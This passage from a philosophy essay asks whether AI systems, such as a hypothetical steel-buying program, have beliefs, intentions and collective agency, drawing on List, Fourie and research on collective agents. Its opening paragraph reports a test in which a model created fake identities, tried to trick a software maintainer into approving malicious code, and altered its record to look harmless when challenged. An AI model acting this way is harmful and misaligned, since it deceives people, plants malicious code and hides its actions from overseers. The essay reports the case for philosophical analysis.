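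But more recent systems can stick to a goal despite obstacles. Fourie describes a cybersecurity test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. To reach its assigned goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence that AI systems form instrumental goals, which are steps nobody asked for that help them reach the goal they were given. It doesn't show that the model had any ultimate goal of its own. But Bratman thinks intentions are in large part for finding means to an end, and employees also spend much of their time pursuing ends that someone else has set.

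Some philosophers object that such systems act only when a person prompts them. Sven Nyholm, for example, prefers to speak of collaborations in which people start and supervise what the machine does. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant but not absent. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for months and deals with threats that nobody listed in advance. The steel-buying program is more like the drone, since one instruction in October leads to purchases until March.

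### Action

When the program buys steel, it sends the order itself, and nobody at the company needs to know. In this respect the program has a better claim to act than the company, which can act only through people.

An AI system's intentions must also control its actions. According to List, an intention controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. This is easy to test on a program because an engineer can rerun a copy with one intention removed, which nobody can do with a company. For example, she could delete the plan to buy less steel and run the copy on the same reports. If the copy still bought less steel, the plan didn't control the purchases. She could then restore the plan, reword the reports and see whether the purchases still fell.

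The program also raises a difficulty for Ludwig, because it replaces a human buyer who had a status role. Ludwig could say that the program merely has a status function, like a banknote, but a banknote doesn't decide what to buy. If no human chose the merchant or the quantity, Ludwig has to say either that the program chose them or that the company made a purchase whose details nobody chose.

### The model, the conversation and the whole system

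If the program has a belief, the belief could belong to any of several things. One is the language model, a fixed set of numbers that engineers produce by training and that thousands of customers may use at once. Another is a single conversation, which researchers call an instance, and which combines the model with a particular text. Some philosophers have suggested that beliefs belong to something in between, such as the model while it plays a certain character.

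To compare models with instances, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times and asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Some of an instance's answers generally predicted its other answers better than another instance's answers did, although the other instance's answers usually helped too. So instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs but can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

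The pump manufacturer's union might use the same model to prepare for its talks with the company. The union's copy could conclude from the union's figures that orders will rise, while the company's copy concludes that they will fall. It makes more sense to say that two bearers disagree than that one bearer, the model, holds contradictory beliefs.

A single conversation is too short-lived to hold the intention to buy less steel by March, because the program may start a new one every morning. The plan lasts because it is in the file, and it has effects because the surrounding program keeps supplying it to the model. The intention is therefore best ascribed to the whole system, including the model, the memory and the tools. List similarly ascribes free will to the whole AI system and not to the computer it runs on. If the company replaced the model but kept the files, the intention could survive,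 as a company's intention can survive the retirement of its directors, but only if the new model could interpret the old notes.

### Nobody to borrow from

When a clerk reads the sales report, everyone agrees that somebody at the company understands it, but they disagree about whether the company does too. When the program reads the report without a clerk, the question is whether anything understands it at all. If anything does, it is the program or some part of it.

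The burden argument changes when it is applied to the program. The program has no members, so the steps about what organisations have only through their members don't apply. An opponent has to argue instead that the program has no concepts or perception at all. That argument would fail against a company unless she could separate the company from its staff.

List also notes that people make up a group agent but only cause an AI system to exist. He compares the system's designers to parents, who help make their children who they are but normally aren't responsible for what the children do as adults. He therefore doesn't need the voting paradox to show that a program's attitudes are more than its designers', because nobody would expect the designers to have a view about next month's steel.

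People learn most of their words from others, and we don't conclude that their concepts belong to their teachers. The same reasoning applies to the objection that the program borrows its concepts from the millions of people whose writing it was trained on. A better version of the objection is that the program's notes mean something only to the people who read them, as Morrison and Mota think is true of a book. But unlike a book, the notes change what the program buys before anyone reads them.

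Rupert's challenge to group minds also has much less force against the program, because the program has no members whose thoughts could explain its behaviour instead. The alternative explanation describes electronic processes, and it competes with an explanation based on the program's beliefs no more than a description of neurons competes with one based on a person's beliefs.

But the company has an advantage over the program. When the sales department entered letters of intent as orders, an auditor corrected the error, and nobody doubts that auditors can know what an order is. If the program makes the same mistake, we can't assume that any part of it knows better. It may correct itself, or it may keep talking fluently about orders while miscounting them. We can find out only by testing it on such cases, and a few good answers will be weaker evidence than they would be from a person, whom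 we already know to resemble us in many other ways.

Philosophers who think that belief requires consciousness will also ask whether the program could be conscious. List sets this question aside by defining agency without mentioning experience.

### Groups of AI agents

If the manufacturer used separate programs for sales, purchasing and transport, we would again have to ask whose attitude it is, because the three together might pursue a goal that none of them had on its own. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, worry that simple AI systems could accidentally combine in this way into an agent with dangerous goals. They propose that a group is a collective agent when we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal.

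To make this precise, they use two causal models. The detailed model contains all the members, while the simple one treats the group as a single agent. One rule, τ, translates what happens in the detailed model into the terms of the simple one, and another, ω, does the same for changes that someone might make from outside, such as a new tax. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change *y* that ω covers,

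P(τ(what the members do), after change *y*) = P(what the group does, after change ω(*y*))

We get the same probabilities whether we work out how all the members will respond to a change and then summarise the result, or summarise the change first and work out how a single agent would respond. The group is a collective agent if the single agent in the simple model responds rationally, given some goal. On the main version of the definition, responding rationally means doing whatever best serves the goal in each situation.

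If everything satisfied a goal equally well, any behaviour would count as rational. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever adapts to changes elsewhere.

A common design for AI systems that learn from rewards shows how a group can have a goal that no member has. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic's only goal is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high rating, so neither aims at reward. But if the critic predicts well, the action it rates highest is the one that brings the most reward, so the two together behave like one agent that seeks reward.

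Jørgensen and colleagues also apply their definition to voting. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen's wellbeing was

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is their own country's pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The simple model replaces the citizens of each country with one agent that has a formula of the same form, with *A*, *B* and *D* in place of *a*, *b* and *d*. If every country does the best it can given what the others do, then

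*q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

Suppose there are two countries, with *B* and *D* equal to 1 in both, and *A* equal to 16 in the first and 14 in the second. The formula gives pollution of 3 and 2, for a total of 5. If a tax makes pollution less attractive in the first country and reduces its *A* to 10, the first country cuts its pollution to 1, the second raises its own to 3, and the total falls to 4. If the citizens' votes produce these results, we can treat the two countries as agents.

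In the simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and compared the simple model's predictions with the votes. Under a voting system that chooses the level with the greatest total benefit and charges voters for the costs they impose on others, the model's average error was 0.062, compared with 1.254 for assuming that nothing would change. When each country adopted the median vote, the errors were 0.142 and 1.248. When each country let one randomly chosen citizen decide, the model did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645. This makes sense because a country that follows a different person each time has no steady goal, even if each of those people is perfectly rational.

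The definition makes collective agency a matter of degree and gives a way to measure it, but it doesn't identify whose goal a group is pursuing. Under median voting, a country may simply be doing what its median citizen wants, like a company whose judgements are those of its median director. The definition also doesn't require concepts or perception, so the three programs at the pump manufacturer could form a collective agent without meeting most of the requirements for belief.

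### Agency without human-like mental states

Some writers on AI governance describe AI systems as agents without requiring them to have mental states like those of human beings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four features: how far agents act without outside direction, how much they can affect their surroundings, how complex their goals are, and how many kinds of task they can handle. A robot might find its way round a room, they say, without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

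A regulator can use this account without deciding whether AI systems have beliefs or desires. If the steel-buying program can spend a million pounds without approval, it needs closer supervision than one that only drafts orders for a buyer to check. But the account still refers to goals, and a functionalist who thinks a goal is whatever guides behaviour in the right way will say that the robot has simple desires, and probably simple beliefs about the room as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can accept this, because they set aside only human-like mental states.

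Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency. A legal agent can create, change or end rights and duties by what it does, intentionally or not, whereas moral agency depends on inner motives and intentions. Agents can also be individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations.

| Type of agency | Example | How Fourie classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult who keeps a promise | Conventional |
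| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal, collective, non-human | A company that sues a supplier | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation that shares the blame for a war | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Moral, collective, non-human | A company that has moral duties | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An AI system that is liable for damage | Controversial |
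| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system that is to blame for damage | Controversial |

Fourie thinks that no AI system is likely to be a moral agent, but that the law might one day treat some as legal agents. The typology doesn't distinguish a company from a group of AI programs, since both are collective and non-human, but only the company has human members whom a court could question or punish.

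List is less willing to leave out moral agency. Suppose the steel-buying program cancels a contract and ruins a small supplier, although its makers, its owners and the staff who ran it were all careful. There may be more blame to assign than these people deserve, as there can be when a company does harm. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone has agreed in advance to accept liability for them.

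With an agreement about liability, a court could decide who must compensate the supplier without asking what the program believed. It couldn't avoid that question so easily if the supplier complained that the program had lied to him. As Smolin and Wilder point out, to deceive someone is to mislead them knowingly, so we can't use an account of AI agency that leaves out belief to determine whether the program deceived the supplier or made a mistake.
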